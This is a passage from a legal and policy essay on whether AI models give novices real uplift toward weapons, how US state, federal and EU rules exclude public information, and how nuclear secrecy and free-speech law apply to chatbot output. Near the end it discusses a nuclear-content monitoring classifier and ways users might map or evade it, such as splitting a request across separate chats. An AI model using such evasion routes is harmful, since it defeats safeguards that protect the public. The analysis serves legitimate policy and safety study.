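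In Zhang and colleagues' analysis of the written answers, people with models were 37 percentage points more likely to correct a major error but did not do significantly more independent research. The researchers conclude that correcting errors may explain the improvement better than gathering information does. However, the margin of error runs from 6 to 67 points and an AI system classified the answers, so this finding is no firmer than the result it seems to contradict.

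Models helped participants confirm their answers only a little. When participants were completely confident, about 45 percent of their answers were right with models and 35 percent without. Even with models, then, they were wrong more than half the time when they felt certain, so they had far less assurance than the government gave Morland's readers. Most participants tried to check what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing different models' answers. On most of the tests with available figures, the best model working alone did better than novices using models, which suggests that the novices often rejected good advice or failed to ask for it.

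### The laboratory trial with 153 novices

None of these studies required participants to do laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the most thorough trial of practical work. From June to August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They worked alone on five tasks that together served as a harmless stand-in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no methods.

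Researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with some of the usual safety filters turned off. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

Five people in the internet group (6.6 percent) and four in the model group (5.2 percent) completed the three central tasks, which was the main measure. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8 percent of the model group succeeded against 55.3 percent of the internet group. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, though the model group finished this task about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the work into 22 steps, a larger share of the model group had completed 21 of them.

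The result of a laboratory trial can reflect all four of a compiler's additions, because poor selection and poor inference both lead to a failed experiment. The trial also provides confirmation that no document can, since the cells either grow or die. But because different errors can lead to the same failure, the trial cannot show which addition mattered. The internet group got the same kind of feedback from its experiments, so it too could learn from failure without a model's help.

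*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary from Active Site, which ran the trial, says the main result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". This is reasonable only if "large" means very large, because with nine successes in total, the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent. A further analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated the effect on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The best single guess is a modest benefit, but no benefit is quite possible. A 2025 trial with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory also suggested a benefit but did not establish one.

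The experts and experienced forecasters whom the researchers consulted had expected far more participants to finish the central tasks, predicting 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the model group. But they did not think laboratory skill would translate directly into attacks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. Presumably they thought other obstacles would remain, such as obtaining materials, which Hong and colleagues had left out of the trial.

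Over the eight weeks, the internet group grew more convinced that a model would have helped them, while the group with models became less impressed by them. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource, which supports the view that much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge that people pick up by watching and doing. If that is right, even a skilful compilation of public text leaves out important knowledge.

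### Skill at the bench or errors in the advice

A later analysis of the same trial, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), weakens that explanation. It draws on participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models, and focuses on an almost pure selection task that people could do entirely at a computer. They had to choose the right items from a list of supplied materials and the right method for combining them.

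In the original study, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials asked for the correct ones, but only 12 completed the task. Many of the failures that seemed to reflect poor manual skill came after participants had requested several items and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more used a wrong method. The 12 successes are 41 percent of the remaining 29, who attempted something that could have worked, compared with 20 percent of all 60.

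The models had often given bad advice at this stage, so the reanalysis shows that hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. Still, better advice might not have doubled the number of successes, because people who made the right choice despite poor advice may have been more careful or capable than the rest, and might also have done better at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the other 31 might have failed later anyway.

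*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) had argued about a week earlier that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and that inexperience is a weak defence. The paper came from scientists at SecureBio, the biosecurity organization that carried out the analysis with RAND. The trial partly supports their argument. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher or an AI model, which Hong and colleagues had not expected, but very few people in either group completed all the central tasks.

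### What developers compare their models with

Each of these results depends on a baseline, and developers use different baselines in setting the thresholds at which they add safeguards. Anthropic's original 2023 policy compared a model with "non-AI baselines" such as search engines or textbooks. Amazon compares a model with other publicly available research or tools, which its researchers interpreted as ordinary web search. OpenAI's April 2025 framework compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. Meta's 2025 framework set a higher threshold, requiring that the model "uniquely" enable a catastrophic attack.

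Suppose a novice's plan would score 20 out of 100 with the tools of 2021, 55 with an existing free AI model, and 60 with a new one. The new model's score is triple the 2021 score and about 9 percent higher than the existing model's. Under a rule like Meta's, the new model might count as adding nothing, because someone else's model already enables nearly the same thing.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the second kind of baseline. Before releasing Beam in November 2026, the company ran a small trial to test whether novices wrote better plans with Beam than with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Graders checked each plan for 14 elements, and no one did any laboratory work. Reflection states that the study is not statistically significant and covers only one pathogen.

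Comparing a new model with an existing one is a sensible way to decide whether one more release matters, and Kapoor and colleagues explicitly allow for baselines other than web search. But this comparison can miss gains that accumulate over several releases. If each of five successive models is 20 percent more helpful than the last, no single release looks alarming, yet the fifth is about two and a half times as helpful as the model before the first. A fixed baseline such as OpenAI's measures the total gain, but it may also require a developer to restrict a model even when withholding it would protect nobody, because people can already download equivalent help for free.

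Warren had made a similar choice in June 1979, when he refused to count the Livermore reports on the library shelf as public. In effect, he compared Morland's article with the literature as it should have been, without those reports. That kept the legal test stable, but he learned less about what a foreign reader could still learn from the article.

It is also becoming harder to maintain a comparison group that uses the internet without AI. Hong and colleagues had to block the AI summaries that search engines now display, and four people in the internet group still reported using AI tools occasionally. A trial that bans AI from the comparison group measures what AI as a whole has added, but fewer people search the internet that way each year.

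### Why results from mid-2025 do not settle the question

The trials by Hong and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues used models of much the same generation, from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026. Rodriguez and colleagues reported in November that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they had found. They also say that newer models cope better with badly worded questions, which matters because novices ask many of them. If wrong advice was a main cause of the weak result in 2025, repeating the trial with newer models should show a larger effect.

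The case for a larger effect is good but incomplete. In the laboratory trial, people who used the models more heavily did not succeed more often at growing cells. In the computer tasks, novices often did worse than the models they consulted. Both results suggest that the effect was limited partly by the users, which a more accurate model would not automatically fix. Some of this limit may disappear as people get used to working with AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do.

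Much of the newer evidence concerns what models can do alone. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner 2026) describes tests that OpenAI reported for the models it released in November 2026. In one, Bio-Probe, the model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis. Seven academics supplied the 21 experimental results, which they had not yet made public. This is a cleaner test of inference than anything in the human trials because the model cannot have read the answers. Another test measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out alone, using harmless organisms. Neither test has a comparison group of people with internet access, so the results show what the models can do but not how much uplift they give.

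Some developers of AI tools for biology publish only part of how a tool works, partly to prevent misuse. The UK AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) tests whether AI agents can recreate such tools from limited public information. If they can, withholding the remaining details protects much less than the developers hoped. In a similar test at Livermore, the Nth Country Experiment, three physicists took nearly three years to show that they could design a bomb from public information.

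There is less evidence on whether current models help novices with practical work. Reflection wrote in November 2026 that it was in the early stages of laboratory trials with more capable models.

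## 2024 to 2026: how AI statutes exclude public information

Since 2024, legislators have drafted laws for the most capable AI models, usually called frontier models. Most of these laws define a catastrophe that developers must guard against. A definition that covered every dangerous fact a chatbot can repeat would also cover much of the material in a university library. California's drafters therefore excluded public information, and drafters elsewhere copied the exclusion. It clearly protects a model that repeats an encyclopedia entry, but its wording leaves unclear whether it protects an answer assembled from ten entries.

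### Two California definitions

SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in August 2024, would have forbidden developers from releasing a very large model if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would "cause or materially enable a critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from an attack with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

SB 1047 excluded some harms that came from information a model "outputs". According to the text quoted in *my takes on sb 1047*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the exclusion applied only if the information was "otherwise reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person from sources other than" a model covered by the bill or a derivative of one. People often summarized this as an exclusion for all public information. A participant in the discussion objected that a developer could still be liable for supplying public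 information that an ordinary person could not reasonably have accessed.

The objection is right. Suppose the only published account of a technique is a doctoral thesis written in Hungarian and held on paper in one Budapest library. The thesis is public, but an ordinary Californian would have trouble getting it and more trouble reading it. SB 1047 therefore gave some weight to the work of finding information, which is part of what a compiler does. The bill did not specify how capable the ordinary person was, although a chemistry graduate can find and understand much that someone without scientific training cannot.

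Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, objecting that it singled out models by cost and size, regardless of their use. His objection was unrelated to the exclusion of public information. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a less demanding law under which large developers must publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state.

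SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three kinds of conduct, and the one relevant to compilations is "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of one of the same four types of weapon. According to ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a database copy of the bill, the definition leaves out the risk from "information" in a model's output if that information is already "publicly accessible" and exists "in a substantially similar form" in "a source other than a foundation model". The bill uses "foundation model" to mean any broadly trained, general-purpose AI model. A California State Assembly committee analysis gives the same wording for the exclusion.

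SB 53 drops SB 1047's reference to an "ordinary person", so the Hungarian thesis would probably count as publicly accessible under SB 53. The newer bill also adds the word "form", which makes the exclusion depend on how closely the published version resembles the model's rather than on how hard the information is to reach.

SB 53 is also stricter about what counts as a public source. SB 1047 would have let a developer cite a small, cheap chatbot that fell outside the bill. SB 53 excludes all foundation models as sources, so a developer cannot excuse its model's output by showing that a rival's model already gives the same help.

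If somebody pastes a chatbot's answer onto a website, the website is literally a source other than a foundation model, and the form is identical. A developer could then use its own model's earlier answer to excuse the next one under SB 53. Judge Warren refused to count the misplaced Livermore reports as public, but SB 53 has no rule about how the information became public.

### Copies in New York and Illinois

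New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. According to the law firm Cooley's summary, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the act's original threshold was a "critical harm", meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. Under that version, harm inflicted by another person counted against the developer only if the developer's conduct was a substantial factor, the harm was foreseeable, and reasonable precautions could have prevented or reduced it.

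A court could have applied that test to a compilation fairly easily, by asking how much the model's help had mattered. But Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendment she signed on March 27, 2026 replaced "critical harm" with California's "catastrophic risk". The law takes effect in January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' definitions as the same, and the amended text in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) includes the exclusion for publicly accessible information.

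The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records that Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law. SB 3261, a bill before the Illinois General Assembly, also copied California's exclusion, but Illinois enacted a different bill, SB 315.

Developers benefit when states use the same wording, because they can write one framework for all of those states. But a California judge's reading of "substantially similar form" would not bind a judge in New York, so the two states' courts may come to apply the same words differently.

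### Europe's code

The European Union's AI Act instead imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they meet those duties. Its safety and security chapter requires every signatory to assess, among other risks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. These include "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" who want such weapons, or significantly increasing the damage they could do.

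The European code has no exclusion for public information. A barrier to entry can be ignorance of a fact or the months a person would need to find the right papers and see how they fit together. A model that removes the second kind of barrier falls within the code's wording even if everything it draws on has been published.

Public availability still matters in Europe. The code sets no baseline for judging whether a model lowers barriers, and a company that compares its model with a good search engine will find a smaller difference than one that compares it with textbooks. The AI Act also defines systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, so a company could argue that a risk any library already poses is not specific to its model. That argument works when the model repeats a published fact, but is much weaker when it produces a synthesis that no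 library provides.

### The federal bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026 (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill refers to public availability in two places (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Its weapons clause replaces California's "expert-level assistance" with "assistance that is not publicly available" and adds cyber weapons to the list. The bill also repeats California's exclusion for information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form.

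Taken literally, the new phrase in the weapons clause would cover the most widely used models least, because help from a free chatbot is itself publicly available and the clause, unlike the exclusion, does not rule out AI models as a public source. The sponsors presumably meant something else. Their summary, Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), says the clause covers assistance "not otherwise publicly available". The word "otherwise" would stop a model's own availability from excusing it, though help available from a rival's chatbot could still do so.

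The summary also shortens the exclusion to "publicly accessible information", leaving out the requirement of similar form. A developer's lawyer could cite this omission as a sign that Congress cared only about the facts, but the summary is not the text of the bill, and drafters leave details out of summaries to save space.

These definitions would have had larger consequences than California's. The bill would license private organizations to judge whether the very largest developers reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, defined as one at which a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. A danger that falls under the exclusion is not a catastrophic risk under the bill, so these organizations would not weigh it against the benefits. "Imminent catastrophic risk" is built on the same definition, so it has the same exclusion.

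Trahan has since revised the bill, and other members of Congress have proposed two more, but none of the three is law. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of their SAFE AI Act on November 19 and a discussion draft on December 2. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises safety frameworks, incident reports and emergency powers, but does not mention public information. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills on licensing, testing and liability, and does not mention public information either.

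As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government standards. These evaluators will need a rule for answers assembled from public sources, whether that rule comes from the statute, a regulation or their own tests. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That phrase fits a model that breaks into a company's computers better than one that answers a question for somebody who later commits an attack.

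None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so if Congress passed one, a developer might have to apply both California's exclusion and the federal rule to the same answer.

### Ten public papers

Suppose a user asks a model for help with a weapon, and it replies in twelve sentences. Each of the first ten reports a finding from a different public paper. The fourth paper gives a figure that is ten times too high, and the eleventh sentence corrects it. The twelfth explains the order in which the findings have to be used. Any good university library has all ten papers, but nobody has cited them together.

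Under SB 53, a developer's lawyer would go through the reply item by item. Each of the first ten sentences has a public source with much the same content. The correction may have one too, if the fourth paper has a published erratum. If the model instead detected a conflict between the figure and the ninth paper and inferred which was wrong, no source contains the correction, and the exclusion does not cover that sentence even on the reading most favourable to developers.

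The sentence about order is harder to classify. It can save a reader months of work, so it is difficult to call it just presentation, although the lawyer could say that it contains no information about the world. Ten findings can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, nearly all of which a competent reader would rule out at once. If 20 plausible orders remained and each took a month to try, an unlucky reader without the sentence would spend 19 months on wrong ones.

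A state's lawyer would compare the whole reply with published sources. The closest match is a paper that contains one of the ten findings but not the correction or the order. No public source contains the reply in a substantially similar form, so the exclusion does not apply to it, although it would apply to ten of its twelve sentences taken separately.

The wording of SB 53 gives some support to the state. If only the facts mattered, the phrase about form would add nothing to "publicly accessible". The text also refers to "a source", in the singular, and a California Legislature analysis that lists the exclusion among the bill's amendments compares a model's output with "a publicly available source". The use of the singular is weak evidence by itself, since California law generally treats the singular as including the plural. A stronger point is that the weapons clause covers "assistance"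 while the exclusion covers "information". An expert who helps someone picks out what matters, corrects mistakes and says what to do first, and this can be much more useful than the facts themselves.

Warren's June 1979 distinction between scattered mentions and a "comprehensive, accurate and detailed" account supports the same conclusion. Under his test, the scattered mentions in the ten papers would not have made the chatbot's reply public. However, Warren was interpreting a different statute, and accuracy is a difficult requirement for a chatbot to meet. The government vouched for Morland's article in court, but nobody has vouched for the reply's twelve sentences. If the model's correction is wrong, the user may be worse off than with the papers alone, and someone would have to check the reply before deciding whether the public already had it.

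Copyright law offers another comparison, because courts have long had to decide when two works are substantially similar. In *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991), the Supreme Court held that anyone may copy the facts in a telephone directory, but that an author's original selection and arrangement of facts can be protected. A judge who borrowed that approach would treat the choice and order of the ten findings as part of what the reply contains. The comparison is limited because copyright requires originality, and an order that is useful to an attacker may be the only one that works, which leaves no room for creative choice.

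### The case for reading item by item

Developers have a serious argument about notice. A company has to decide before release which risks to assess. It can check whether a particular fact is in print, at least for the facts its testers think of, but it has no practical way to check whether anybody has ever put ten facts in a particular order. Chatbots also compose nearly every answer afresh, so if a new arrangement always defeated the exclusion, developers could hardly ever use it, and legislators do not normally write exclusions that never apply.

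The argument works against an extreme version of the state's reading, but the word "substantially" allows a moderate one. A reply that paraphrases a chapter of one textbook is similar in form to the chapter, even if no sentence is identical. Developers also need the exclusion only for the tiny fraction of chatbot answers that could contribute to a catastrophe.

They can also argue that the law should not penalize people for repeating what everyone may read. The Supreme Court relied on this older principle in *Florida Star*, and Learned Hand thought in 1945 that arranging and condensing public facts did not make them forbidden. If each of the ten sentences is legally harmless, the state needs a clear reason to treat the page differently. Executive Order 13526 provides one for government records by referring expressly to an additional association that the separate items do not reveal. SB 53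 has nothing so explicit. California's drafters may never have looked at the federal classification rules, but they could have added "including information compiled from several sources" or wording to the opposite effect.

Both arguments would have been stronger against SB 1047, under which a developer that misjudged the exclusion could have been sued over mass casualties. SB 53 does not forbid a model from giving any particular answer. Developers choose their own risk thresholds, and the state can seek penalties if they fail to publish their framework, depart from it or mislead the public about catastrophic risk. If a developer includes assembled answers in its assessments and a court later rules that this was not required, the developer will only have done some unnecessary testing.

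The opposite mistake could harm the public more. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, which includes harm resulting from a catastrophic risk. Suppose an attacker kills 60 people with help like the twelve sentences. A company that reads the exclusion item by item could decide that the risk came from public information, so it did not count as a catastrophic risk and the company had nothing to report under that heading. Officials might then not hear about the case from which they could learn the most about what assembled public facts can do.

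A regulator could partly avoid choosing between the two readings by running an uplift trial instead of comparing texts. If the model helped novices no more than a library did, the exclusion would apply. The baseline has to be the library rather than a folder of the ten papers, because whoever prepared the folder would already have selected the relevant papers. SB 53 does not require such a trial or name a baseline.

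### What OpenAI has said after attacks

Companies have already used public availability to defend themselves, in cases too small to meet any of these statutory definitions.

On January 1, 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, an active-duty American soldier, blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the explosion, which injured seven people. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and firearms while preparing. OpenAI said the chatbot had given him information publicly available on the internet, along with warnings against harmful or illegal activity.

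That may well be true of each answer, but it does not show whether Livelsberger would have found the same information with a search engine, or how long it would have taken him. He was a trained soldier and presumably needed less help than most people. His training therefore supports OpenAI's view that ChatGPT made little difference, whether or not the information was online.

OpenAI made the same defence after a shooting at Florida State University killed two people in April 2025. The state's attorney general opened a criminal investigation of the company in April 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had advised the accused gunman on weapons and ammunition and on when and where he would find the most people. OpenAI said that ChatGPT was not responsible for the crime, that it had given factual answers with information that could be found broadly in public sources, and that it had not encouraged anything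 illegal.

Both replies were statements to the press, not rulings, and they address only part of the Florida allegation. The busiest hour at a student building is not a secret, and a student might ask about it to avoid the lunch queue. Prosecutors were concerned about the combination of questions, because one user asked about guns, ammunition and crowds and got an answer each time. Every answer could be publicly available even if the user had never put all the questions to any one public source.

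The effect of the defence also depends on the kind of claim. Under section 842(p), the federal law on explosives instructions, public availability is no defence for a speaker who knows that the recipient plans a violent crime, though it is far from clear how a prosecutor would prove what a chatbot's developer knew. In a negligence suit, availability bears mainly on causation, because a company can argue that the attacker would have found the same facts without its product. To rebut this, a victim's family would need evidence of what that attacker could have found and put together alone, some of which may be in the chat logs. For example, a user who asks basic questions and misunderstands the replies probably could not have done the same work in a library.

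## 2025 and 2026: the First Amendment and nuclear secrecy law applied to AI

Under the Atomic Energy Act, a correct account of a nuclear bomb can be Restricted Data even if all its sources are in a library. An AI company may therefore be right that its chatbot's answer is public information and still have no defence. Congress has passed no such law for chemical or biological weapons, so an order against a developer would need another legal basis. In either case, the developer could invoke the First Amendment, but no court has settled whether it protects a model's output.

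### Does "all data" include a chatbot's answer?

If a private physicist's deduction about bomb design is born secret, the same deduction by a language model presumably is too, because the Act does not mention who or what produces the data. The model's answer is exempt only if the government has declassified its contents. The Department of Energy keeps a running list of what it has declassified, according to Mark and Scher's September 2025 paper on how American law would treat restrictions on AI.

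After the *Progressive* case, the Department declassified a one-sentence statement of the hydrogen bomb's basic concepts and added that any elaboration would be classified. A chatbot can lawfully repeat that sentence, but a correct explanation of it may be Restricted Data, even though Morland's article has been in libraries since 1979.

A developer has no easy way to find out whether such a reply is correct, because it cannot expect officials to say. The Department's rules on nuclear classification, 10 CFR part 1045, forbid people with access to Restricted Data to confirm or expand on the accuracy of secret material that has reached the public. This "no comment" policy guards against the kind of confirmation the government gave in 1979.

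The same rules let the Department classify privately generated nuclear data. It did so in 2001 for parts of SILEX, a laser method of enriching uranium developed by an Australian company, and announced the decision in the Federal Register without revealing the data. That approach works for one industrial process with a known owner, but a chatbot generates a new answer for each user, and officials will never see most of those answers.

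The Department's internal order on classification comes closest to the compilation argument. Under it, staff may classify unclassified facts that together make a classified statement, and also a large collection whose selection, arrangement or completeness adds enough value. The second ground is broader than President Obama's order allows, since under that order a well-indexed collection stays unclassified unless it reveals a new association. But the internal order governs the Department's employees and contractors. To apply the same idea to a chatbot, a court would have to interpret the words "all data" to include such compilations, and Learned Hand's reasoning in *Heine*, though about a different statute, would count against that interpretation.

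### Who would be communicating it

Section 2274 punishes a person who communicates Restricted Data. The Act's definition of "person" covers individuals, companies and institutions, but not software, so a prosecutor would have to choose between charging the user and charging the developer.

The user is easier to prosecute than the developer. Section 2275 makes it a crime to acquire Restricted Data in order to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, so a foreign agent who gets a weapon design from a chatbot for that purpose breaks the law even if the developer does not. A student who asks the same question out of curiosity does not violate that section, but she might violate section 2274 if she posts the reply with reason to believe a foreign weapons program will use it.

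Section 2274(a) requires intent, so it would rarely apply to developers, who seldom want to help a foreign weapons program. Mark and Scher quote only that part, which makes the Act look narrower than it is. Section 2274(b) requires only "reason to believe such data will be utilized" to harm the country or help a foreign one. Courts have hardly interpreted those words, but in *Gorin v. United States* (1941) the Supreme Court said that similar language in the Espionage Act required bad faith. If section 2274(b) also requires it, a developer that tests its model and installs filters is fairly safe. The developer knows that some of its users work for foreign governments, but that knowledge falls well short of reason to believe that one of them *will* use a particular answer.

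The developer's legal position is worse once it has a warning about a particular user. Suppose its monitoring software flags a conversation in which a man says he works for a foreign weapons laboratory, and the chatbot keeps answering him for a week. A prosecutor would have a much stronger case against that company than against one that didn't monitor conversations. This could discourage monitoring, though perhaps not by much, because a company can have reason to believe something even if it deliberately avoids finding out.

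Section 2274 might also apply to open models, whose developers publish the weights, the billions of numbers that determine how a model responds. The section covers information "involving or incorporating" Restricted Data. If a model will produce such data on request, the government could argue that the weights incorporate it and that releasing them communicates it to everyone. The developer could reply that nobody can find a bomb design by reading the weights, and that a good physics library would "incorporate" one in the same sense. This reply is strong if the model learned only from public sources, but weaker if the training data included a leaked secret, which the model could repeat.

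The Act would let the government ask for an injunction before the weights were released. The government would then face the same difficulty as in 1979. It could claim that the model reveals core information that nobody has published, or rely on the compilation argument, which Judge Warren never had to accept.

### Testing nuclear risk with the government's help

A developer whose staff lack security clearances has trouble finding out whether its model is dangerous. They do not know which answers are right, and a successful test might leave them holding Restricted Data. Anthropic therefore began working in April 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for American nuclear weapons. Working in a secure environment, NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous information out of Anthropic's Claude models.

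In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it and the NNSA had also built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and concerning. The NNSA supplied a list of warning signs, written at a classification level that allowed it to share them. Anthropic built the classifier from this list, generated artificial prompts to test it, and asked the NNSA whether the results matched the right labels. Because the prompts were artificial, Anthropic did not have to show officials its users' conversations. The NNSA could judge the labels without explaining its secrets.

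The NNSA also had to select what the classifier should look for. Anyone who reads a list of those things learns what matters, which is presumably why the Department withheld the Nth Country Experiment's bibliography. If a classifier visibly blocks some questions and allows similar ones, a patient user can also learn which questions worry the government. Anthropic described its classifier as an experimental system that monitored a percentage of conversations, and silent monitoring reveals less than a refusal.

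In the preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the weapons queries, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. Its errors were therefore all missed weapons queries. These were 3.8 percent of all prompts and 5.2 percent of the weapons queries, so about 73 percent of the prompts must have been weapons queries. The test used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*. Out of 300, roughly 219 would have been weapons queries and only 81 harmless, and the classifier would have missed about 11 of the weapons queries.

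A classifier that wrongly flags 3 or 4 percent of harmless conversations could still get a perfect score on 81 harmless prompts by luck. The share of real conversations that are dangerous is also far below 73 percent. If 10,000 people ask about reactors, medicine or the news for every one who wants a weapon, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would produce about 100 false alarms for each real case.

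Once in use, the classifier raised some false alarms. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged conversations that were only about those events. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. Reviewing conversations together may also help detect someone who asks for the pieces of an answer in separate chats that each look innocent. Anthropic also reported that the classifier caught the company's own testers, who did not know it was running.

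### Is a model's answer anybody's speech?

If the government ordered a developer to block such answers, the developer would probably argue that the order restricts speech. The government could reply that a model has no rights and that nobody has spoken.

Eugene Volokh, who wrote the 2005 article on crime-facilitating speech, thinks the developer has the stronger argument. In an essay introduced in the post *Journal of Free Speech Law* on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, he, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue that the First Amendment should protect a model's output because of the rights of its creators and, more importantly, its users. Sunstein (2024) similarly argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* that restrictions on AI raise serious constitutional questions if they affect human speakers, listeners or readers. Courts have long recognized a right to receive information.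 In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to ask the post office to deliver foreign political propaganda addressed to them.

Peter Salib disagrees in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He is a law professor who also advises the Center for AI Safety, an organization concerned with catastrophic risks. He argues that speech is protected only if it has a protected speaker, and that a chatbot's output has none. In his view, the user is not speaking, because people ask a chatbot questions to hear something they have not already thought of. The developer is not speaking either, because it builds the system to say almost anything and cannot predict what it will say. If a chatbot names its favourite number, its programmers would probably not name the same one. Salib compares the developer to a parent, who does not speak through her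 child.

Salib still thinks the output deserves some protection, just as the words of a foreigner abroad do, because Americans may want to hear them even though the speaker has no First Amendment rights. He relies on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which the Supreme Court let the government keep out a Belgian Marxist whom American academics had invited to speak. He reasons that if a legitimate reason was enough to exclude a man for his politics, preventing mass murder is enough to exclude instructions for a chemical weapon. But *Kleindienst* was an immigration case, and courts defer to the government more on who may enter the country than on what people inside it may read.

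Salib also compares AI to a tool for speaking, such as a loudspeaker or a theatre. The government may regulate such a tool if the rule serves a substantial interest, is reasonably well tailored to it, and leaves people other ways to communicate. Salib would have regulators target output that goes beyond education and gives material help in making especially dangerous compounds, rather than forbid output about chemistry in general.

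Under that test, an order that stops a chatbot from combining ten public papers burdens readers lightly, because the papers remain available. But if a reader could easily combine them without the model, the order also prevents very little. The government would therefore need evidence that the model helps people more than the papers alone do, and would have to explain to a judge why the 2025 laboratory trial found no clear effect.

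Volokh and Salib agree more about weapons than the titles of their papers suggest. Volokh says in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* (2024) that AI output remains subject to the existing First Amendment exceptions, and in 2005 he was willing to restrict speech that could contribute to a nuclear or biological attack. They differ mainly on how much the government must prove and how far a restriction may extend beyond the worst cases.

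### *Garcia* and later rulings

A court considered the question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself after long conversations with chatbots on the company's Character.AI app. She sued the company, its founders and Google. The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred all her claims because the app's users had a right to receive its speech.

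In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Orlando, refused to dismiss most of the claims. She agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, as a beer seller had once asserted the rights of young men who could not legally buy her beer. But she found that the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". They had compared chatbots to video games and social media without showing how chatbots resemble them. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a person makes an expressive choice when a platform lets an AI decide which posts to remove.

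Conway left open whether the output was speech, writing that she was "not prepared to hold" that it was at that stage. People often misdescribe the decision as a ruling that it was not speech. She also held that the app was a product insofar as the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. A lawsuit over weapons instructions would be hard to fit into that division because the harm would come from the content of the answer, but the family could argue that the missing filter was a design defect.

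In *AI and the First Amendment* (2026), Corbin Barthold of the technology policy group TechFreedom calls Conway's remark about strung-together words "curious". He argues that if AI output has no protection, officials could forbid a chatbot to discuss Gaza or slavery, or order it to repeat the government's views. He adds that developers make editorial choices when they select training data and build filters, and that calling a chatbot a product changes nothing, since a book is a product too. The danger he describes is real, and it is a good reason not to adopt the broadest version of Salib's theory. It is a weaker reason to protect weapons instructions, because a law can describe them without mentioning politics.

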